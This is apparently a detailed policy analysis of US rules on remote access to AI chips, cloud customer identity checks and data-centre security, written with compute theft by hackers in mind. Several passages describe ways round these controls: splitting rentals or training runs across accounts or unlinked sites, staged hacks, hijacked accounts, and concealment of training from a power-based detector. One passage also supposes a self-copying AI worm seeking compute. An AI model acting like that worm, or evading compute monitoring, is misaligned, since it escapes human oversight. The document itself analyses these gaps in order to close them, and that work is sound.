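### The rule of November 2026

The administration acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment, until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale takes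 this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a supplier to get a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to certain companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS will decide applications case by case.

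"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the measure of chip power that BIS already uses to classify hardware. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported by The Vanguard USA. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would perform 10^23 operations in about four days. They would take about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 threshold in the American reporting laws.

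The limit therefore suits the aim of slowing China's development of large models, but it does much less against small, specialised ones. A Chinese company could stay below the limit and, in under a week, train a biological model of the size that concerned the drafters of Biden's order. It would not need to hack anyone. Other controls on weapons programmes might still apply.

BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Otherwise, a tenant could easily avoid a limit on each data centre by spreading one large job over several buildings. BIS apparently counts data centres without such links separately, so a Chinese company might try to rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. It could run ten smaller projects that way, but to train one large model it would have to make the sites work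 together, which might turn them into linked data centres.

Morrison Foerster expects industry to comment on the limit and on how capacity is added up. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest. That is ordinary legal planning, but a similar separation could let an operator supply the same total in smaller parcels, which would be a loophole in the new rule.

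The control continues to apply after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later decides to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen, the data centre then needs a licence, even though the original exporter did nothing wrong. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the duty falls on the owner, the operator or any other party making the transfer. BIS can regulate a foreign cloud company under a law about goods because it treats the change in how the company uses its chips as a transfer of them, though they stay in the same racks.

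According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers also need a licence when an intermediary uses the rented chips to train or supply models for restricted companies. For example, a Singaporean developer could not avoid the rule by renting 1,000 H100s in its own name to train a model for a client in Beijing. However, BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users, because it did not consider them the same threat to national security.

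The rule appears to have little effect on data centres inside the United States. It requires a licence for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, but not for moving chips from California to Virginia. BIS presents the rule as a way to deal with data centres in third countries. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to rent controlled chips in Virginia than in Johor, even though American officials could inspect the Virginian data centre far more easily.

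### What suppliers must find out

Section 744.24 depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. Jones Day points out that BIS uses the EAR's usual definition of knowledge. In practice, a chip dealer therefore has to ask a foreign data centre who its customers are and who owns them, and keep records of the data centre's own checks. The dealer must also warn the buyer that a later switch to restricted customers would need a licence.

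The National Law Review describes a data centre's refusal to answer as a red flag that the exporter has to resolve before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further and advises suppliers that, after a refusal, they are presumed to know of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may also need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

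A second part of the rule concerns smuggling more than rental. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which has a separate requirement with an exception for preapproved entities. The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

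Data centres already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", so the immediate risk to an operator is being unable to buy more chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day period.

The rule also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced entry for model weights. This slightly helps a thief who trains a model on someone else's chips and then copies the weights abroad, because prosecutors can no longer cite that entry.

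### Whether renting was already illegal

BIS maintains that the rental trade violated its rules all along. In October 2023 it restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review essay reports that, in BIS's view, a chip installed in Malaysia to provide computing power to a Chinese company was always "for" that company. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

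The phrase can have that meaning in some cases. If a Malaysian company builds a data centre to a Chinese firm's specifications and rents all of it to that firm for five years, it is natural to say its chips are for the Chinese firm. It is much less natural to say this when an ordinary cloud company buys chips for its general business and some of its customers turn out to be Chinese.

A good deal of evidence also suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not read its own rule this way. In the same 2023 notice, BIS asked the public about rented infrastructure, which would have been odd if it had just restricted the practice. WilmerHale notes that BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable".

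In guidance issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed licences to supply controlled chips to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement dates from 17 November 2023 and applies even to subsidiaries operating outside China. The guidance leaves open whether a chip that a Malaysian company owns and operates is "for" its Chinese tenant. The Bureau also told bona fide data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using the chips they had.

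If BIS is right, there was never a cloud loophole, because the suppliers and data centres involved were violating the rule and the government failed to enforce it. Companies that now service those chips would risk violating General Prohibition Ten, which forbids dealing with items known to have been exported unlawfully. If the critics are right, the companies were using a real loophole, and BIS closed it in November 2026. The critics have the better case for ordinary cloud services, since BIS had told the industry that such services were outside its rules and had asked Congress for the power to control them.

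The dispute matters little in cases of theft. Even under BIS's reading, a supplier that sends H100s to a German university is not exporting them for a hacker who breaks in two years later.

It is unclear whether BIS had the power to adopt the new rule without the Remote Access Security Act. According to WilmerHale, the agency appears to be claiming wider authority than before, because it is regulating a service that foreign companies perform outside the United States. BIS can reply that it is still controlling exports and transfers of chips, and that attaching conditions to how buyers use them is not new. That defence is stronger for new shipments than for chips already installed abroad when the rule took effect. The bill would strengthen BIS's authority over those installed chips.

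### When the data centre has been hacked

BIS wrote section 744.24 for data centres that sell computing power. In its press release, BIS describes the aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements", a phrase that suggests an agreement between two parties. BIS mentions "algorithmic theft" in the background to the rule, but as something that a hostile state might carry out using the computing power. Whether the rule covers an intrusion depends on whether a data centre "provides" access to someone who has broken into it.

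In ordinary English, a data centre does not provide computing power to someone who steals it, just as a shop does not provide goods to a shoplifter. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a similar view of stolen technology in its 2016 rule on hackers. If it applies the same approach here, a data centre that loses the use of 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company's hackers has not provided them with computing power, and the dealer that sold it the chips had no knowledge of a prohibited use.

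The intruder's own legal position is less certain than it was before November. The rule requires the owner, the operator or any "other party making the transfer" to obtain a licence for a later change of use. A prosecutor could argue that a hacker working for a company in Beijing is such a party, because he has diverted the chips to that company's use. This argument was harder to make before the rule, because BIS did not seem to regard a change of cloud customer as a transfer. BIS now does so for large restricted customers. But the prosecutor would still have to explain how the data centre was "providing" computing power when it did not know the power was being taken.

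Even if that argument succeeded, the rule would cover few thefts. The stolen computing power would have to exceed the equivalent of about 750 H100s and go to a company from a restricted country, or to someone acting for one. The rule would not cover a criminal gang in Romania that hijacked 5,000 chips for itself, or a Chinese company's hackers if they took only 500.

Poor security alone is unlikely to count as knowledge under the EAR, whose standard is awareness of a high probability. An operator that never changes its default passwords is careless, but most operators with bad security do not expect a Chinese company in particular to take over hundreds of their chips. A dealer that sells to such an operator has even less reason to expect it. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act mentions negligence, but the rule is not based on that bill.

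The situation changes once the operator knows about the theft. Suppose the police tell a data centre that contractors for a company in Shenzhen are running jobs on 1,000 of its chips, and the manager leaves them alone because the hardware would otherwise be idle. After a few weeks this looks more like a free rental than a theft, and BIS could reasonably say that the data centre was providing the access. An operator that promptly removes the intruders would be in a much better position.

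A dishonest operator might also stage the theft. It could agree to leave credentials where a Chinese customer would find them, take payment through another company, and later claim to have been hacked. This would be a violation, since the operator knowingly supplied the computing power. BIS therefore has a reason not to believe every report of a hack. Payment records would probably be the best way to distinguish staged thefts from real ones, because a real victim loses money.

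False identities are harder to classify. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s through a shell company that claims to be Japanese, the data centre has agreed to provide the chips, but not to that customer. It has supplied a restricted company, but it violated the rule only if it knew, so the quality of its checks matters a great deal. If the Chinese company instead steals the login of a real Japanese customer, the data centre may have checked that customer's ownership perfectly and still not know who is using the chips.

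## Customer identity checks at cloud providers

American officials first planned identity checks at cloud companies because of hackers, some years before they worried about Chinese developers renting AI chips. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, addressed foreign hackers' use of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of raw servers and chips over a network. If any rule on computing power was written with thieves in mind, it would probably be this one.

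### Foreign hackers on rented servers

According to *Executive Order 13984* (Federal Register, 2021), foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data and attack critical infrastructure. Investigators needed legal process to find out who had rented a server, and by then the hackers had often moved to another one and destroyed the evidence. Foreign resellers, who rent capacity and resell it to their own customers, made the hackers even harder to trace. A senior official quoted in TechRadar's *Trump looks to block foreign actors from US cloud computing services* described individuals who rented thousands of servers and resold them to people who abused them.

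O'Brien (2021), in *Statement National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, claimed that hackers' abuse of rented servers had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including the breaches of FireEye and SolarWinds. He called the lack of identity checks a "security loophole", but it was a coverage gap, because no rule required providers to ask who their customers were. The hackers' attacks were crimes whether or not they had rented the servers lawfully.

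The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules under which American providers would verify the identity of any foreign person with an account. Providers would record the customer's name, address, national identification number, means of payment and contact details, along with the internet address, date and time of each login. The Secretary of Commerce could also make providers refuse or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for a whole country where many people rented servers for hacking.

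The order defines "malicious cyber-enabled activities" as unlawful activities that seek to compromise or impair the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. A foreigner who takes over a company's cloud account is surely doing this, so he is the kind of person the order targets. But the order defines an "Account" as "a formal business relationship established to provide IaaS products to a person". An intruder has no such relationship with the provider, so the provider has no new customer to verify and no account of his to close.

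The drafters knew that hackers also work through other people's systems. Section 3 of the order called for a report that would examine, among other things, how far people in the United States were "compromised or unwittingly involved" in the hackers' activities, and recommend ways for providers to share information with each other and the government. The section on identity checks has no similar provision.

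### The 2024 proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the plan to AI. It required reports from American developers, and it also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained certain large models, and to have foreign resellers check their own customers. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden presented the order as a further step to address the hacking emergency that President Obama declared in 2015.

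The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in a single proposed rule, two and a half years after the first deadline. Providers would have had four main duties:

- **Identification.** Each provider would collect basic details from every customer and verify the identity of foreign ones. It would do the same for beneficial owners, the people who exercise substantial control over a customer or own at least a quarter of it. The proposal dropped national identification numbers as too burdensome.
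- **Records.** Providers would keep the evidence from these checks for two years after someone last used the account or the provider closed it.
- **Training reports.** A provider would report to the Commerce Department when it knew, or should have known, that a transaction could let a foreign person train a large AI model that might be useful to hackers.
- **Resellers.** Providers would deal only with foreign resellers that ran similar checks, and would have 30 days to drop one after receiving evidence that it did not.

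Under the proposal, a model would be reportable if it could assist with some part of a cyberattack and either met the technical conditions for a dual-use foundation model or had other worrying technical features. Examples of such assistance include finding software vulnerabilities and tricking people into revealing secrets. The department left the technical conditions to a later notice, which might have set a compute threshold. It said it feared that foreign hackers would rent large clusters to train models that could assist or automate their attacks. The drafters therefore considered criminal developers, but as customers of cloud providers.

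The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, depending on how many resellers it covered. It budgeted about 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, for each new account. Several commenters on an earlier notice thought hackers were clever enough to evade identity checks. ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but argued that flaws in the proposal would make it ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen were more favourable in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, where they considered the identity checks an important step despite their limits. However, they advised against requiring the training reports until American allies adopted similar rules.

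The proposal has not become a legal duty. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, wrote in June 2026 that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share information about them with the government. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which also ended the mandate for the training reports and the reseller checks. The 2021 order has a separate basis. *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a White House message to Congress from that month, still cited the 2021 order as part of the response to the hacking emergency. A future rule could therefore revive the basic checks without a new order. The export rule of November 2026 requires chip suppliers to ask foreign data centres about their customers, but it does not create a general identity check.

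### Checks triggered by compute use

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme designed for AI. It borrows from banking, where know-your-customer checks establish who a client is and who owns or controls it. Providers would apply thorough checks only to customers whose total compute use passes a threshold, set initially at about the amount needed to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. They could estimate that total from billing records, without looking at the customer's code or data.

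A provider would usually know about a large project beforehand, because a customer that wants thousands of chips has to negotiate with the sales team. For other customers, the provider would count chip-hours and issue warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or at least as much.

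The checks would cover the company's directors, its owners and the general purpose of its project. Providers would report customers who matched a government-defined high-risk profile, such as companies that had unexplained funding or exchanged large amounts of data with a country of concern. They would also watch for changes, such as when a customer who had ordered chips to run a finished model seemed to be training a new one.

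*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives cloud providers four roles. As securers, they protect models and data from thieves and attackers. As record keepers, they store information that links computing to real people and helps investigators after an incident. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some properties of their computing work, and as enforcers, they restrict customers who break the rules. Airlines already play similar roles for governments by keeping passenger records, checking passports and refusing boarding.

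Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could probably distinguish large-scale training from other work, and measure how much compute it used, with data they largely already have. Providers would need access to the customer's code and data to find out what data a model was trained on or whether the developer had tested it. Heim and colleagues would also extend identity checks to American customers above a frontier threshold, whereas the 2024 proposal required verification only of foreigners.

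Both papers deal with malicious customers. The main danger Egan and Heim discuss is "structuring", a term from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Some clients avoided this by splitting their deposits, which Congress later made a crime. A developer could likewise split a training run among several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim propose that each provider look for a single customer behind several accounts, and that providers compare information with one another. Competition law may restrict such exchanges, so they ask for official guidance and suggest cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers two companies have in common. For shell companies, they propose ownership registers and government spot checks.

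Technical progress has made structuring easier. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that newer methods make it more practical to train one model in several places because they need far less communication between groups of chips. They are unsure how often anyone will use these methods to avoid oversight, but they warn that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is not keeping pace. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, however, proposes a detection method based on what cloud providers can realistically observe, tests it against several kinds of adversary, and concludes that detection is probably feasible.

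### When someone hijacks an account

Suppose a drug company in Boston rents chips from a large cloud provider, and an intruder abroad steals a password from one of the company's engineers. The provider checks identities when a customer opens an account, but the intruder uses an existing account, whose owner passed any checks long ago. The 2024 proposal would not have required the provider to verify the drug company's identity, because the company is American.

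The proposal required verification of an American customer's account if a foreign beneficial owner was added to it. This does not help against an intruder, who controls the account but neither controls the company nor owns any of its shares. He also has no reason to notify anyone.

Suppose a thief uses a drug company's cloud account to train a model. The provider counts the chip-hours and adds them to the company's total. If the total reaches the threshold in Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider looks up the customer and finds a real business with known directors and a plausible need for computing power. The check works as designed, but it identifies the account holder rather than the thief.

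The provider would not send a training report to the Commerce Department, because its customer is American and the intruder has made no transaction with it. If the victim were a company in Munich, the provider might send a report containing that company's name, address and payment details. Officials would then learn that a large training run was taking place, but they would begin by investigating the wrong developer.

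The proposal's closest provision to this problem covers identity theft. It would require each provider to have procedures for cases in which a criminal had used someone's compromised information to open a fraudulent account. That offence is similar, but it occurs when the provider is checking documents and has some chance of noticing a forgery. An intruder with a stolen password uses an account that has already passed those checks.

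Nobody in the Boston case has violated the proposed rule, because the violations it lists are all failures by providers, such as having no identification programme or not reporting a transaction they should have known about. The intruder has committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the identity rule gives him no duties. This gap is more serious than the one in the rules for AI developers, because the 2021 order was meant to help investigators identify foreign hackers.

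Customer identity checks are harder to apply to computers that nobody rents out. A university that runs a cluster for its own researchers, for example, has no cloud customers to identify. Egan and Heim leave open the possibility of including companies that use very large clusters internally, but such a rule would still start from a known operator and the projects it declares.

A self-spreading AI program raises a similar difficulty. Egan and Heim mention a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute to copy itself, and they want providers to ensure that whoever obtains compute is a legitimate legal entity. This check would stop a program from opening an account in its own name. But if the program took over the drug company's account, the provider would still have a legitimate entity on file.

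### What a provider can still notice

The remaining signals come from how someone uses the chips and who has to pay for them. The compute warnings are probably the slowest of these. If the threshold is 10^25 operations, an intruder running 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about 146 days to reach the first warning, at 50 per cent of the threshold. By then, at two dollars per chip-hour, the extra charges would have come to about $7 million.

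The victim would probably object to the first monthly bill, which would be about $1.4 million higher than usual. But if it pays a fixed price for reserved chips, the bill may not change, and its engineers might notice only that the chips were unexpectedly busy. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing might also take a while to question the extra charge.

Comparing a customer's current use with past use should be faster. A provider might notice that a customer who normally runs short chemistry simulations has started a single job that keeps 1,000 chips busy day and night. It could then call the customer to ask about the job. Egan and Heim suggest this sort of monitoring to catch customers who misstate their purpose, but it also works for intruders because it does not depend on the name on the account. It is less useful when the victim is an AI developer that normally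 trains large models.

Login records could also help providers detect stolen accounts. The 2021 order treated records of internet addresses as part of the "ongoing verification" of who owned an account, and the 2024 proposal included these addresses in the basic customer data. A login from an unfamiliar place may be the first sign of a stolen password, but it may also come from an engineer at a conference, so the provider would need to check with the customer through another channel.

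A thief who divided work among several victims' accounts would weaken one of the remedies for structuring. Providers that compared customer lists to find one developer behind many accounts would find several real, unrelated companies. The accounts would still show technical signs of working on the same task, so detection methods are more useful against theft when they examine the work itself rather than rely on customers' names.

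*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from outside the computer system, using a building's electricity consumption. Many chips training one model together repeat the same cycle of work, which produces a rhythm in the building's power use. In simulations of a site whose operator claimed only to be running finished models and made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The paper also tests eight ways of hiding training, only one of which evaded the detector. The detector still caught at least 87 per cent of those runs over a full day, and in small-scale training tests this way of hiding needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

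Kimpson and colleagues designed the method for inspectors who do not trust the data centre's operator. In a theft, the operator is usually honest and has better information than a power meter provides. The meter could still help if an intruder had tampered with the operator's records, since a stolen password would not normally give access to separate measuring equipment. But the meter can show only that somebody is training a model, so an extra training run would be much harder to recognise as theft at a cloud data centre where several customers train models lawfully.

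The provider can suspend the account as soon as someone discovers the intrusion. Egan and Heim count this as an advantage of cloud access over exported chips, which a government cannot switch off. The intruder loses the computing power but keeps any model weights he has already copied.

Usage records could then help investigators estimate how much computation went into his model. If he used 1,000 H100s for 30 days at the same speed, the model took no more than about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk. This would give officials some idea of how worried to be, though they could not tell from the records what the model could do.

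For hijacked accounts, the 2024 proposal focused on the wrong evidence. It would make providers keep the documents a customer had provided, and a record of how they were checked, for two years, but in a hijacking these identify the victim. The minimum records listed in the preamble do not include logs of the work done on the chips. Elsewhere, the preamble mentions better system and network logs as a security practice that might earn a provider an exemption from the identity checks. Those logs would be more useful than the checks against someone using a stolen password.

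### The Cloud Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department if the customer had links to an adversary of the United States. The sponsors say that existing law prevents providers from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, which leaves a provider unsure what it may do when it suspects a customer.

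Moolenaar also said that the legislation would "require" companies to protect their products by verifying their users' identities, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary reporting scheme. The sponsors' main concern was Chinese companies that rent chips they cannot buy. For example, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre (cited in Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The bill concentrates on American cloud companies, so it might not cover a case like this unless one of them was involved.

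An intrusion would not clearly qualify under the sponsors' description, because the drug company, which is the customer, has no links to an adversary, and the intruder, who may work for one, is not a customer. A court could read "customer" to include anyone using the service, particularly since the bill is meant to encourage reports. A provider might also report in good faith before it knew whether the account holder or an intruder was responsible.

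The legal protection matters less in a theft. A Chinese company that rents chips through a front has strong reasons to oppose disclosure of its records, but the drug company wants the intruder caught and can agree to let the provider share the records it holds. Noticing the intrusion is harder, and a voluntary right to report helps with that only if the provider already monitors how its customers use their chips.

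## Security conditions on data centres and tracking of chips

Identity checks do little to keep an intruder out of an account that already exists. In the last months of the Biden administration, BIS tried to improve security more directly by making it easier for foreign data centres to buy American AI chips if they met high security standards for their buildings, networks and staff. Some of the conditions mention theft, and others would have made it harder.

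### Why regulate the possible victim

BIS can often stop a data centre from getting the chips it needs, so it can demand better security against hackers in exchange for them. It cannot impose conditions directly on a hacker who hides abroad, because it cannot inspect him and he will not apply to it for a licence.

Owners have their own reasons to keep intruders out, but these may be too weak. Losing the use of 1,000 H100s for a month costs a company about $1.4 million. If the intruder trains a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the harm falls on other people, and a company that considers only its own losses will not spend money to prevent it.

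The EU also imposes security duties on possible victims of compute theft, but only those that provide a model with systemic risk. An export condition can apply to any data centre operator that seeks enough controlled chips, including one that has never hosted a frontier model. However, BIS cannot use such a condition to bind a company that operates only in Virginia, because domestic sales do not need an export licence.

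### The validated end-user programme

A validated end user is a company that officials have approved in advance, so suppliers can send it controlled items without applying for a licence each time. BIS already ran such a programme for companies in China and India. In October 2024, it added a version for data centres, open in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo (Federal Register, 2024).

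Besides the military uses behind its earlier chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security worried about models trained on advanced chips making it easier to develop cyberweapons or biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also thought chips in well-protected foreign data centres could do a lot of good, for example in medicine and education. According to its *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), the programme would protect national security by ensuring high standards of physical and cyber security.

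An applicant had to list its current and potential customers and describe who could enter the building or log in to its systems. It also had to submit plans for monitoring the network and investigating incidents, and state how much compute each intended use required. Officials from four departments reviewed the application, and the host country's government had to give assurances about safe and secure use.

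The reviewers also had to consider whether the applicant could "guard against both the misuse and diversion of computing resources". This comes closer to describing compute theft than the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 do. In export control, diversion usually means goods ending up with someone other than the approved buyer. Here BIS applied the word to computing resources, which could include the use of chips that never leave the data centre. But it did not mention hackers in this passage, and may have meant operators who rent to the wrong customers. One of its sample conditions was a promise not to provide computing power above set limits to countries of concern.

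An approved data centre had to report twice a year on its chips, its customers and what they used the chips for. Officials could also inspect its records on site. Its application for approval stated how much compute each use required, so a large unexplained job might have stood out, but it would have appeared under the name of the customer whose account the intruder had taken over.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

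The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. The rule expanded the controls on chips, revised the programme for data centres, and created an export control classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models.

BIS argued that increasingly capable models would help malicious actors, including people without specialist training. For example, a model trained on chemical or biological data might give laboratory instructions to a non-expert and help troubleshoot failed experiments. BIS also expected large economic and social benefits from such models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly described working with companies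 and foreign governments on security standards as they built their AI industries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the resulting bargain, in which companies and countries would get access to the best American models and chips if they accepted safety and security measures.

ECCN 4E091 applied only to "closed" weights, meaning those the developer had not published. A validated company could store them in the United States and close allied countries. It could also store them in most other countries, but only in a facility that a company from the allied group owned or operated and that met the main security conditions. It needed BIS's permission to train such a model outside the allied group, or to rent out raw computing power for that purpose to a company headquartered outside the group.

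The rule also limited where validated companies could put their chips. An American company with the broadest status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. A company from an allied country could place no more than a quarter of its computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. BIS would have counted chips by their physical location, so hijacking a cluster would not have changed these totals, even if someone in China used all of its computing power.

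### Protecting weights, chips and their use

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* contains the security conditions. They protect three things, and only some of the conditions would hinder an intruder who wants to train his own model.

| What the conditions protect | Main requirements | Effect on an intruder who trains his own model |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Separate machines, limits on how fast data can leave, approved storage sites | Small |
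| Use of the chips | Network security, usage logs, staff vetting, checks on customers | Probably large |
| Chips as objects | Guards or intrusion alarms, no windows in server areas, secure transport, regular counts | Almost none, unless he needs to enter the building |

The conditions on weights were the most exact. A data centre had to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to them. If a connection was fast enough for someone to copy the weights in six months, the data centre could offer access only through a narrow interface, such as one for putting questions to the model. For example, a model with 500 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up one terabyte. Someone could copy it in six months over a connection of about 63 kilobytes per second, which is much slower than many home internet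 connections.

These limits would hardly have affected a thief who wanted only to use the chips, since he could leave the owner's weights alone. The network security conditions would have caused him more trouble. Data centres had to meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, a demanding American government standard for cloud services, and an independent assessor had to confirm this every year. They also had to log how people used their systems, vet staff and run a programme against insider threats. BIS wanted them to focus particularly on insiders who could "enable access or prohibited uses by individuals or any other entities", so it had considered at least one kind of unauthorised use, in which an employee helps an outsider.

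The supplement mentions theft by name only in connection with transport. The data centre had to work with the chip supplier on anti-theft measures for shipments, and report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. It had no equivalent duty to report that an intruder had used its chips. But it had to tell BIS if it failed to meet any of the conditions, and a serious break-in might reveal such a failure.

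Another clause made the data centre responsible for ensuring that nobody used controlled items to support certain activities or organisations, including the Chinese military. The clause does not mention whether the data centre knew about the use. On a literal reading, a data centre would have breached it if hackers working for the Chinese military briefly ran a job there, even if its security was excellent.

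That would be a harsh result for the victim of a crime, and in 2016 BIS had taken the opposite view of stolen technology. But one of the main sanctions was loss of validated status, which officials might reasonably withdraw from a data centre that hostile hackers could enter, even if its operator was not to blame. A fine would be much harder to justify in that case.

### What remains of the conditions

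On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS also promised to formally rescind and replace the rule. Data centres had been given a year to meet the conditions on network security, model weights and staff (BIS, 2025), so these duties, the strictest in the rule, were still eight months from taking effect.

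In July 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed the security supplement in its contents. BIS did not remove the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, when it restricted remote access to chips. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), BIS also removed the related licence exceptions and authorisations. Katten lists the validated end-user programme for data centres among the parts that BIS abolished, although BIS had created it three months before the Diffusion Rule.

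Some security conditions still apply through individual licences. The January 2026 rule on selling H200s and similar chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires an exporter seeking case-by-case review to describe the physical security at the buyer's site. The exporter must also name any intended remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and several other places. If the buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

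These conditions are much weaker than those of 2025. When BIS introduced the rule, it said that the recipient must have demonstrated "sufficient security procedures", but the certification requires only a description of physical security and sets no standard for it. The main protection against remote misuse is customer screening, which does not stop someone with a stolen password. The exporter must also confirm that no prohibited military user "will be granted remote access", but hackers gain access without being granted it.

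Security at a Chinese data centre may do little to keep the chips from the Chinese military, since an army laboratory that wanted to use them might simply ask the company that owned them. The conditions have probably also had little effect so far, because the approved sales had not led to any shipments by May.

Under a separate arrangement, most shipments of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, which officials review with a presumption of approval, and shipments to certain preapproved companies need none. The approval process lets American officials demand security measures from each company, but the licensing rules that Legal 500 summarises do not show which measures they have obtained. Any such measures would depend on agreements with particular companies or governments, not on the general standard that BIS set in 2025.

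### Tracking where chips are

In late 2026, members of Congress were more interested in where chips were than in how well data centres protected them. The Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, would require makers of advanced AI chips to track where their products are and alert the government when they suspect that a prohibited user has obtained some. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the bill is a response to chips that companies sell lawfully abroad but that later end up in China. Lau and colleagues report that in November lawmakers circulated possible language from the bill for inclusion in the annual defence bill. House leaders of both parties supported adding some chip restrictions.

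At the end of November, Nvidia announced it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking technology. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from three congressional committees that week. Nvidia also signalled that it was open to government limits on chip exports to American adversaries, after years of resisting tighter controls. The tracking requirement applies to cloud companies as Nvidia's customers, whereas the bill would place a legal duty on the chipmaker.

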